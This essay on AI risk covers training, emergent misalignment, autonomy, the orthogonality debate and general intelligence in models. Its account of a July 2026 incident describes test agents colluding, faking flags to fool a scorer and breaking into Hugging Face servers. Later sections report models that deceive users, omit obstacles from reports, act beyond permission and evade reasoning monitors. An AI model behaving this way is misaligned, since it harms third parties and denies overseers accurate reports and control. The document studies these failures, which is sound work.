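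On the first round the prediction is 2, which is too low by 4. The slope is 2 × 2 × (−4), or −16, so w goes up by 1.6 to 2.6. On the second round the prediction is 5.2 and the slope is −3.2, so w goes up by 0.32 to 2.92. Further rounds move w towards 3, which fits the point exactly. Nobody typed 2.6 or 2.92 into the program, and if the point had been (2, 8), the same instructions would have moved w towards 4.

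Anyone who knows a little algebra can see where w will end up in a case this small, but a programmer can still be surprised. If she sets the step size to 0.3 instead of 0.1, w jumps from 1 to 5.8, then back to −0.92, and the swings keep getting larger. Turing's explanation fits well, since she wrote every rule but hadn't worked out what followed.

Developers fit a language model in much the same way, with billions of numbers in place of w and an error that grows as the model assigns less probability to the text that came next. This takes little code, only a few hundred lines for a small model. None of those lines specifies how to reply to an angry customer or what to do when a task turns out to be impossible.

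Developers still have a great deal of influence, because they choose the data and what earns a high score, and they can retrain the model if they dislike the result. But they can't find and correct the line responsible for a bad answer, as the tax programmer can. They have to change the training, then test the model to find out what else has changed.

Samuel could say that 2.92 still came from the programmer, because it follows from her rules and data. In that sense, somebody put in everything that comes out of a computer, but "put in" then covers every consequence of the rules, including those she would have hated. If "put in" means only what somebody had in mind, the claim is false for trained models.

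### Bad code and bad advice

One experiment shows how far the effects of training can spread. Betley and colleagues (2025) took language models already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, reports that the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful replies to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned system behaves in ways people did not intend.

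*Nature* published a version of the research in January 2026, and Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model rarely wrote insecure code before the extra training, but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, up from 0%. Its replies to requests for philosophical reflections included the view that AI should enslave humanity.

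The models did not change in this way when Betley and colleagues trained them on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. So flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The models apparently learned something about the code's purpose as well as its content, though according to Nature Asia (2026) it remains unclear how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another.

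The trainers did choose harmful examples, and most of the models' answers to unrelated questions were still acceptable. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist who commented for the Science Media Centre Spain, called the effect surprisingly broad only "in some cases". The experiment is still a good counterexample to the idea that a model contains only the behaviour its trainers had in mind, because they trained the models to write bad code and the models also gave bad advice. Now that developers know about the effect, they can test for it, so it may become fairly predictable even though nobody specified it.

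### Four kinds of autonomy

People who worry about losing control often say that machines are becoming autonomous. Chen and colleagues hold that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, while the European Union's legal definition of an AI system mentions it. The word can mean at least four things. A system may run unattended, choose the means to a goal that someone gave it, set subgoals (intermediate aims) on the way to that goal, or revise its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake.

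| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Coding agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs unattended | Yes | Yes, during a game | Yes, sometimes for days |
| Chooses means | No, it follows one fixed rule | Yes, it picks the moves | Yes |
| Sets subgoals | No | Only loosely | Yes |
| Revises final goals | No | No | Some drift away from the task, but nobody has shown a lasting change |

The chess engine's entry for subgoals depends on how strictly you use the word. The engine compares the positions its moves could lead to, and its choices may look like a plan to win a pawn or double its rooks, but it doesn't have to write down such a plan. A coding agent often writes one, listing steps such as reproducing a fault, finding its cause and testing a repair, and changes the list when something fails.

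Even the simplest kind of autonomy can be expensive, as Knight Capital found when its faulty trading code ran unattended. But people can usually anticipate what a thermostat might do wrong, because it has only two things to do. A system that sets subgoals can fail in many more ways. Samuel called subgoals "subsidiary intentions" and found them harmless because they come from the programmer's own aims. But a subgoal only has to help with the task, and it may violate other things the programmer cares about, as it could if a system broke into another company's computers to pass a test.

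### The Hugging Face incident

That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an AI agent attacks a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieves a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

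On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They also read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the software that marked their results, would check how they had obtained their flags. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

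By 11 July their search had led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Of the about 1,200 agents that used the message board in the period METR studied, about 700 took part in the attack. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

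The agents gained nothing by it, because the scorer OpenAI used did not check how they had obtained their flags. They could have earned full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

### What the agents were after

METR, working with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to establish why the agents joined in. These agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The AI found that 97 were interested in the scorer, such as in getting hold of its code; 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts; and 66 in passwords or equipment that agents could share. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer.

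None of this resembles the malice that Searle thought a murderous machine would need. In late July, after it emerged that the agents were looking for answers to their test, Fortune (2026) went further and suggested that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. METR's later findings contradict the claim that it didn't know, because the agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted the same problem and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

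A few agents refused to take part. One asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. However, Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The evidence they tried to fake was meant for the scorer.

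Some of the agents may have revised their final goals, but their training could also explain what they did. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to seek whatever might be useful to the group. METR describes agents that risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that training. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July incident isn't clearly such a case, because the agents gained access in order to pass a test.

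These conclusions about motive are less certain than the sequence of events. A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude described adding numbers the way schools teach it but used a different method. METR did not have time to check the 100 classifications in detail. It also had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, to read most of the material. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

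### Was it the people's fault?

Someone who agrees with Samuel could reply that people caused all of this. They asked the agents to hack, set many of them impossible tasks and left off the usual safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, also stresses human error. In ERR News' *AI professor* he says that people find it very hard to set the limits of a task precisely enough, and that competition encourages carelessness. He notes that everyday chatbots wait for instructions, and he puts the present threat to civilisation at close to zero. (He does expect a future superintelligence to be very hard to control.)

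OpenAI's own account gives this reading a good deal of support. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about it. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, it found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

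That last figure comes from the company whose safeguards were in question. If it is right, the surroundings people build for a model make an enormous difference. Some risk would still have remained, because a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough for hundreds to follow within hours. But with so few agents on the board, none of them might have made the discovery.

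Human error explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face. It explains less well why they tried, since their instructions were to attack one program through one flaw. The computers were working normally, so this wasn't the kind of malfunction Samuel set aside. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. So people probably caused the agents' persistence by rewarding it, though nobody had asked for it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. That seems fair, and "human error" can describe both failures, as long as the term isn't taken to mean that better instructions would have been enough.

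### A tool or an agent?

Experts were divided over this question well before the summer of 2026. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their opinions formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

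For four of Field's statements, the table shows how many respondents agreed overall and each group's average answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
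| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups hold surprisingly similar views on whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they differ much more on whether people could turn such a system off. These respondents therefore disagreed less about what machines would be like inside than about whether people could still intervene.

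Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% must have held both opinions.

Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, at most about ten people, and most of them came from one fellowship programme, so their averages are a rough guide at best. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. He suggests that explaining such ideas better would help. It might, but people who already find the subject alarming are also more likely to read about it.

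### Determined, predictable, controllable

The administrator with the passwords starts from the fact that the agent is running a program. But she needs to know whether anyone could stop the agent in time, and that is only loosely connected to whether it is running a program.

A program determines a system's behaviour if the program, its stored numbers and its inputs together fix everything the system does. Language models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random, but the random numbers are also inputs. Behaviour is predictable if somebody can tell in advance what it will be. It is controllable if somebody can stop or change it in time to make a difference.

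Being able to predict something is different from being able to control it. The laws of physics determine an eclipse, and astronomers can predict it centuries ahead, but nobody can prevent it. Someone playing against a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, or he would play as well as it does, but he can close the program whenever he likes. Predictability also comes in degrees, since he can be fairly sure the engine will win even though he doesn't know which moves it will make.

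Lovelace and Samuel were right that programs determine what computers do, if the program includes the numbers produced by training. Predicting that behaviour is a separate problem, which testing helps with. Control depends on other things, such as who is monitoring the system, what it can access and how fast it acts.

OpenAI could have ended the July test runs at any moment, but it didn't know that it needed to, which is the situation Wiener compared to a nerve disease. The monitoring system OpenAI uses now would not have changed the program the agents were running, but the company says the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

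For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The July attack took hours to spread, so that limit would probably have been short enough, but a faster system could do its damage before staff finished checking.

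## Would a more intelligent machine have better goals?

If people can't always stop a machine in time, its goals matter a great deal. Some people worry less about this because they expect a very intelligent machine to have sensible goals. The usual counterexample is Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth, including people, into paperclips. Critics object that a machine that did this would be stupid.

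### "A true intelligence"

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute defended a view of this kind when she debated Russell on the Munk Debates podcast. Russell argued for the motion that the pursuit of "true AI" is a major existential risk, and Mitchell argued against it (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. She thought it would be a mistake to call a general-purpose AI's intelligence superhuman if it used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task, because it would lack common sense that ordinary people have.

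This view has a lot of merit. Nearly every instruction is incomplete, and someone who goes out to buy milk knows without being told that they shouldn't steal it. A machine that couldn't fill such gaps would be bad at most jobs. Mitchell also argued that people are far from understanding intelligence, which includes common sense, and that AI research has proved "so much harder than we thought", according to the Computing Community Consortium, on whose council she sat. She wanted people to worry more about surveillance, bias and untrustworthy systems.

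Russell compared AI developers to King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his family. Developers give a machine a fixed objective, such as maximising clicks on a web page, and that objective gives no weight to anything they leave out. He thought it would be very hard to put everything people care about into one objective. A machine built this way might understand what its makers really want and still maximise clicks.

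Russell and Mitchell were partly arguing about the meaning of "intelligence." Russell meant the ability to get results, while Mitchell included a kind of good sense about what people need. If they took Chalmers's advice and banned the word, they could still disagree about whether anyone could build a machine that gets results but lacks that good sense.

The Live Science essay of September 2026 suggests that a true intelligence might spare the people who keep its power stations running. It might also realise that it knows the physical world only through texts, video and sound, and therefore "tread with caution". The essayist worries more about "incomplete intelligences", such as the paperclip machine, with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure. These could do harm because they don't know any better.

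Neither of his reasons implies that the machine would have good goals, though. A machine that spares technicians only because it needs electricity has no reason to spare them once it can run the power stations itself. Caution is just as useful for pursuing bad goals as good ones.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that greater intelligence does not necessarily bring better goals. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, have almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other, with a possible agent at nearly every point. By intelligence he means instrumental intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

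His main argument is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. If a programmer reversed the scores in a chess program, the program would look for ways to lose instead of win, and would search just as well as before.

Bostrom also thinks people have a poor sense of what a mind might want, because they have only met minds that evolved. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky: old science fiction magazine covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, and the artists presumably never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. A real alien would be a product of evolution, so it might care about food, injury or its young, but an AI need not care about any of them. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on an island than one with human values.

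Bostrom argues that high intelligence wouldn't guarantee that a machine acts well. A philosopher might object that an intelligent enough machine would form beliefs about right and wrong that would move it to act well. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume, though, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine could have other desires strong enough to override them, or it could be extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

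Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but he points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in the sense that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis requires. Similarly, Bostrom says there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, but a machine could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

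The "more or less" in the thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very stupid system couldn't hold a complicated goal in its memory, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Bostrom protects his thesis from several of these objections by keeping "intelligence" narrow. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this narrowness spoils the larger argument in which people use the thesis. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

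1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true if you interpret each one charitably, but they object that "intelligence" then means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far better than people in virtually all domains of interest. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, which is also what Legg and Hutter's formula measures. An argument is invalid if a key word changes meaning between its premises.

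One reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the second premise would then be true of only one part of a superintelligent machine's mind, and the other parts might still affect its goals. The argument needs a single meaning of "intelligence" that makes both premises true, and they try each meaning in turn.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the second one looks doubtful. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them for moral reasons and act on the change. Someone brought up to do nothing but count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A machine better than people at virtually everything should be able to wonder about this too. To defend the premise, you would have to claim that the machine couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revision.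 Since people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revisions, Müller and Cannon say that any such claim needs a substantial new argument.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they think the first one is doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go far better than people do, but it threatens nobody because it deals only with the game. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game and work out, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that can do the general's job seems to have general intelligence, not just instrumental intelligence.

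Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary, vastly improved AlphaGo. In the usual story, it can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals. They reply that the people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption, and that it would make "existential risk" a risk only by the speaker's own values. The other is that a machine might recognise what is right but have no motivation to do it. They accept that this is possible, but say that it would need its own defence, and that anyone who could defend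 it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

They don't claim to have shown that AI is safe, and they say someone may yet find a sound argument for existential risk. A machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### A hundred paperclips or five

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that works out that it can't win while switched off is using instrumental intelligence, because it is reasoning about how to win, even if it is no longer thinking about the board. He can hardly think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental until someone shows him an exception.

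He then considers the four claims about reflection. A superintelligent machine could, by definition, reflect on its final goals. It probably would sometimes, though he thinks nobody knows how often. It would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because that is what AI researchers mean by a goal. The fourth claim is that it would rarely or never revise its goals. To decide whether one goal is better than another, the machine needs a standard, and the only one it has when it chooses is its present goal.

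Suppose that a machine with the goal of making paperclips considers whether to protect forests instead, and correctly predicts the results.

| Choice | Paperclips made | Hectares of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 100 | 2 |
| Switch to protecting forests | 5 | 80 |

The machine compares 100 paperclips with 5 and keeps its goal. It can predict how many hectares it could save, but that number doesn't affect its decision. A machine that already had the goal of protecting forests would compare 80 hectares with 2 and keep its goal too. More intelligence would improve the predictions in the table without changing which column the machine uses to choose. Bostrom lists protecting one's present final goals among the instrumental goals that almost any intelligent agent would have.

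There are exceptions, in which a machine's existing goal gives it a reason to adopt a new one. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI capturing the paperclip machine and ordering it to preserve ecosystems instead. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it can find. If the machine obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The machine changes its goal because doing so will result in far more paperclips. Bostrom describes an agent that adopts the final goal of honouring its commitments so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

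Müller and Cannon point out that people don't seem to work like this. Häggström attributes this to people lacking a clear view of their own final goals, if they have any, which makes them easy to influence. That may be true of some people, but somebody who gives up a family feud after years of thought doesn't seem more confused than the relatives who carry it on.

The argument also assumes that the machine has one definite, stable final goal. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips, Häggström answered that the final goal of a machine that did so would never have been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what he was defending. The assumption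 is doubtful for today's language models, since nobody writes a final goal into them and they may have no single goal.

### Knowing what people want, and caring about it

Häggström's answer to the AlphaGo example depends on two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine. In the weak sense, the machine can consider whether the thought is true. A superintelligent machine could consider any thought that people can, including the thought that some things are more important than Go. In the strong sense, the machine can also conclude that the thought is true. Greater intelligence sometimes makes a thought less accessible in this sense. For example, a cleverer person is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

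Whether the machine would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means winning fewer games of Go, killing everyone isn't bad as long as the machine wins just as often. If "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing everyone would be very bad and still do it, because its goal is to win at Go.

Mitchell's argument has the same gap. Working out what someone meant by a careless order takes knowledge, but doing what they meant also requires a goal that makes their meaning matter. Con artists are often very good at understanding what other people want. A paperclip machine with excellent common sense could know that its makers never wanted this many paperclips and still make them.

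Some of OpenAI's agents seem to have done something similar when they noted that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway.

Better understanding would still make a machine safer if its goal were to do what people mean, because it can't do that without knowing what they mean. As its common sense improved, it would be less likely to take a wish too literally, as in the Midas story. Mitchell's view is therefore reassuring about machines that already have roughly the right goal.

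### If there are moral facts

Häggström has one serious reservation, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. Every sufficiently intelligent machine would be good only if objective moral truths exist, such a machine can discover them, and knowing them makes it act on them. Philosophers disagree about all three conditions. Häggström doubts that all of them hold, but he accepts that if they did, most of his reasoning would fail and the paperclip machine would probably abandon paperclips.

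Bostrom concedes less, because he thinks a machine that plans brilliantly might lack the ability to grasp moral facts. Müller and Cannon could reply that such a machine wouldn't be generally intelligent. But that would only settle what to call the machine, and people would still need to know whether anyone could build it.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström, in which a machine that kept revising its goals might settle into one of several stable sets. Developers would then have less freedom to choose its goals than the orthogonality thesis implies, and they would need to start it with goals close to a set that people could live with.

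Even a machine that discovered the moral truth and obeyed it might be bad for people. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that position. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which probably wouldn't be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine uses nearly all the rest of the accessible universe to create pleasure.

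Häggström concludes that uncertainty about ethics should lower our estimate of the risk without removing it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance it is true should put the overall risk at 8%. To put it at 0.1%, they would have to be 99% sure of the Tall Order, which is more confidence than most people have about anything in moral philosophy.

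### Possible or likely?

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which machines are possible. In a footnote, Bostrom says that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, but that giving a superintelligent machine the goal you want might not be easy in practice.

The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, is a good reply to anyone who says that intelligence guarantees good behaviour. But it gives almost no information about how often intelligent machines will behave badly. A goal can be possible but rare, just as any face of a die can come up even if the die is weighted to show a six 99 times out of 100. People often mistake the thesis for the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals have no statistical connection. If that were true, the goals of a future AI would be like a random draw from all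 possible goals, and disaster would be almost certain because most of those goals leave no room for people.

How likely a machine is to have good goals depends on how people build it. Nearly all developers want machines that do what customers ask and don't kill anyone, and they train language models on human writing, which is full of human concerns. A machine might also be unable to model social life well without picking up some concern for others, though the success of con artists is evidence against this.

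There are also reasons to expect trouble. Developers may reward the wrong thing because clicks are much easier to measure than whether people are better off. Training also rewards anything that scores well, including cheating that nobody notices, and OpenAI found that one of its training runs had reinforced complex cheating. None of these considerations gives a precise probability, but unlike the thesis alone, evidence about training can change the estimate.

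### Do abler models behave better?

Recent models provide some evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in internal tests the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and could use outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe.

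*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

The gain in ability and the loss of restraint may be connected. OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to stop before finishing a task, which it calls "model laziness", and Jain said it is hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle won't go on to bypass a restriction. But OpenAI hasn't established that this was the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that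 the company will look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use further training to reward correct behaviour. If that training works and leaves the model just as capable, it will be a small piece of evidence that ability and behaviour can vary separately, as Bostrom's thesis implies.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes its system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model as its most capable releases for cybersecurity tasks. On most alignment tests, they behaved about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. So one more capable model behaved worse than its predecessor and another behaved about the same, which is far too little evidence to establish a trend.

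The same system card gives a reason to distrust the comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, an improved score could reflect that ability rather than better behaviour. thezvi expects the tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore takes a similar score as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

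Better tests still couldn't settle whether greater intelligence generally leads to better goals. They measure whether a model stays within its instructions and reports honestly, and a model might do both in pursuit of many different final goals. Developers also work hard to make their models behave, and they hold back some that don't, so released models would tend to look good even if intelligence didn't improve their goals. A long run of well-behaved models wouldn't refute Bostrom, because he claims only that an intelligent machine with bad goals is possible.

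Badly behaved models also wouldn't refute someone who believes that true intelligence brings good goals. She could say that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't intelligent enough, or that it was one of the incomplete intelligences the Live Science essayist worries about. That might be right, since no existing model is superintelligent. But if she says the same about every misbehaving machine, however capable, she has made good behaviour part of her definition of intelligence. A company with a very capable new model would then have to find out how it behaves before anyone could call it truly intelligent.

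## Is intelligence one quantity, and does it give power?

A machine with bad goals can do only as much harm as its abilities allow. Most people who worry about AI expect machines to become more intelligent than we are and to gain power over us as a result. Sceptics question both claims. It isn't always possible to say which of two things has more of some quality. A champion swimmer and a champion weightlifter each beat the other at their own sport, so it is hard to say which is more athletic. If intelligence is like that, machines might overtake people at one skill after another without ever becoming smarter than people overall.

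Good's intelligence explosion depends on this comparison. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines are better designers too, so they can design better machines still.
5. So machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

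Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 needs further support. A machine that designs better than people may not be able to design something better than itself. Even if it can, the gains might shrink. If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21% better than the first one. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats the explosion as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains from the intelligence it applies to improving itself.

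### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared English schoolchildren's marks with their ability to tell similar sounds apart. At one school, marks in classics and French had a correlation of 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Even marks in mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart had a correlation of 0.45. Psychologists have since found, in nearly every large set of mental tests, that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

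Spearman explained this by dividing each score into a part that reflects a general factor, which he called g, and a part specific to the test. Each test has a loading, which measures how closely its scores follow g. If one test has a loading of 0.9 and another 0.5, their scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. In a typical set of tests, g accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores.

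The correlations between test scores don't show that the brain contains a single thing called g. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate artificial test scores from many independent causes, and got the same pattern of correlations. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated small abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though there is no general ability.

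The general factor also describes only how people differ. Nearly every adult can follow a simple story, so that ability contributes little to g, but a machine without it would be severely handicapped.

### Do AI models have one?

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in the journal *Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in 591 language models that had taken 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The scores were positively correlated, and a general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. They left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or achievement, as a student's high marks might reflect being clever or having studied hard.

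This result is unsurprising. If you tested children aged 5 to 15 together, their vocabulary would correlate with how far they could jump, because both improve with age. Models' scores on different tests probably correlate for a similar reason, since they improve with size and amount of training. Many publicly available models are also adapted versions of a few originals, so 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would. A smaller analysis by Burnell and colleagues (2023), of 29 models on 27 tasks, found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and the basic skill of predicting language.

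Epoch AI assumes a single quantity when it calculates its Capabilities Index. As *Over eight months of progress in two* explains, the index combines many benchmarks into one score, which lets people compare models even after the strongest ones get nearly everything right on the older tests. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, then choose the values that best fit this formula:

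expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it should score 88%. Epoch's published values are about 126 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The index compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether Astra is more intelligent than a person.

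One number per model fits the scores well, but not perfectly. Epoch's Greg Burnham (2025) looked for a second pattern and found one he called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their general level predicted.

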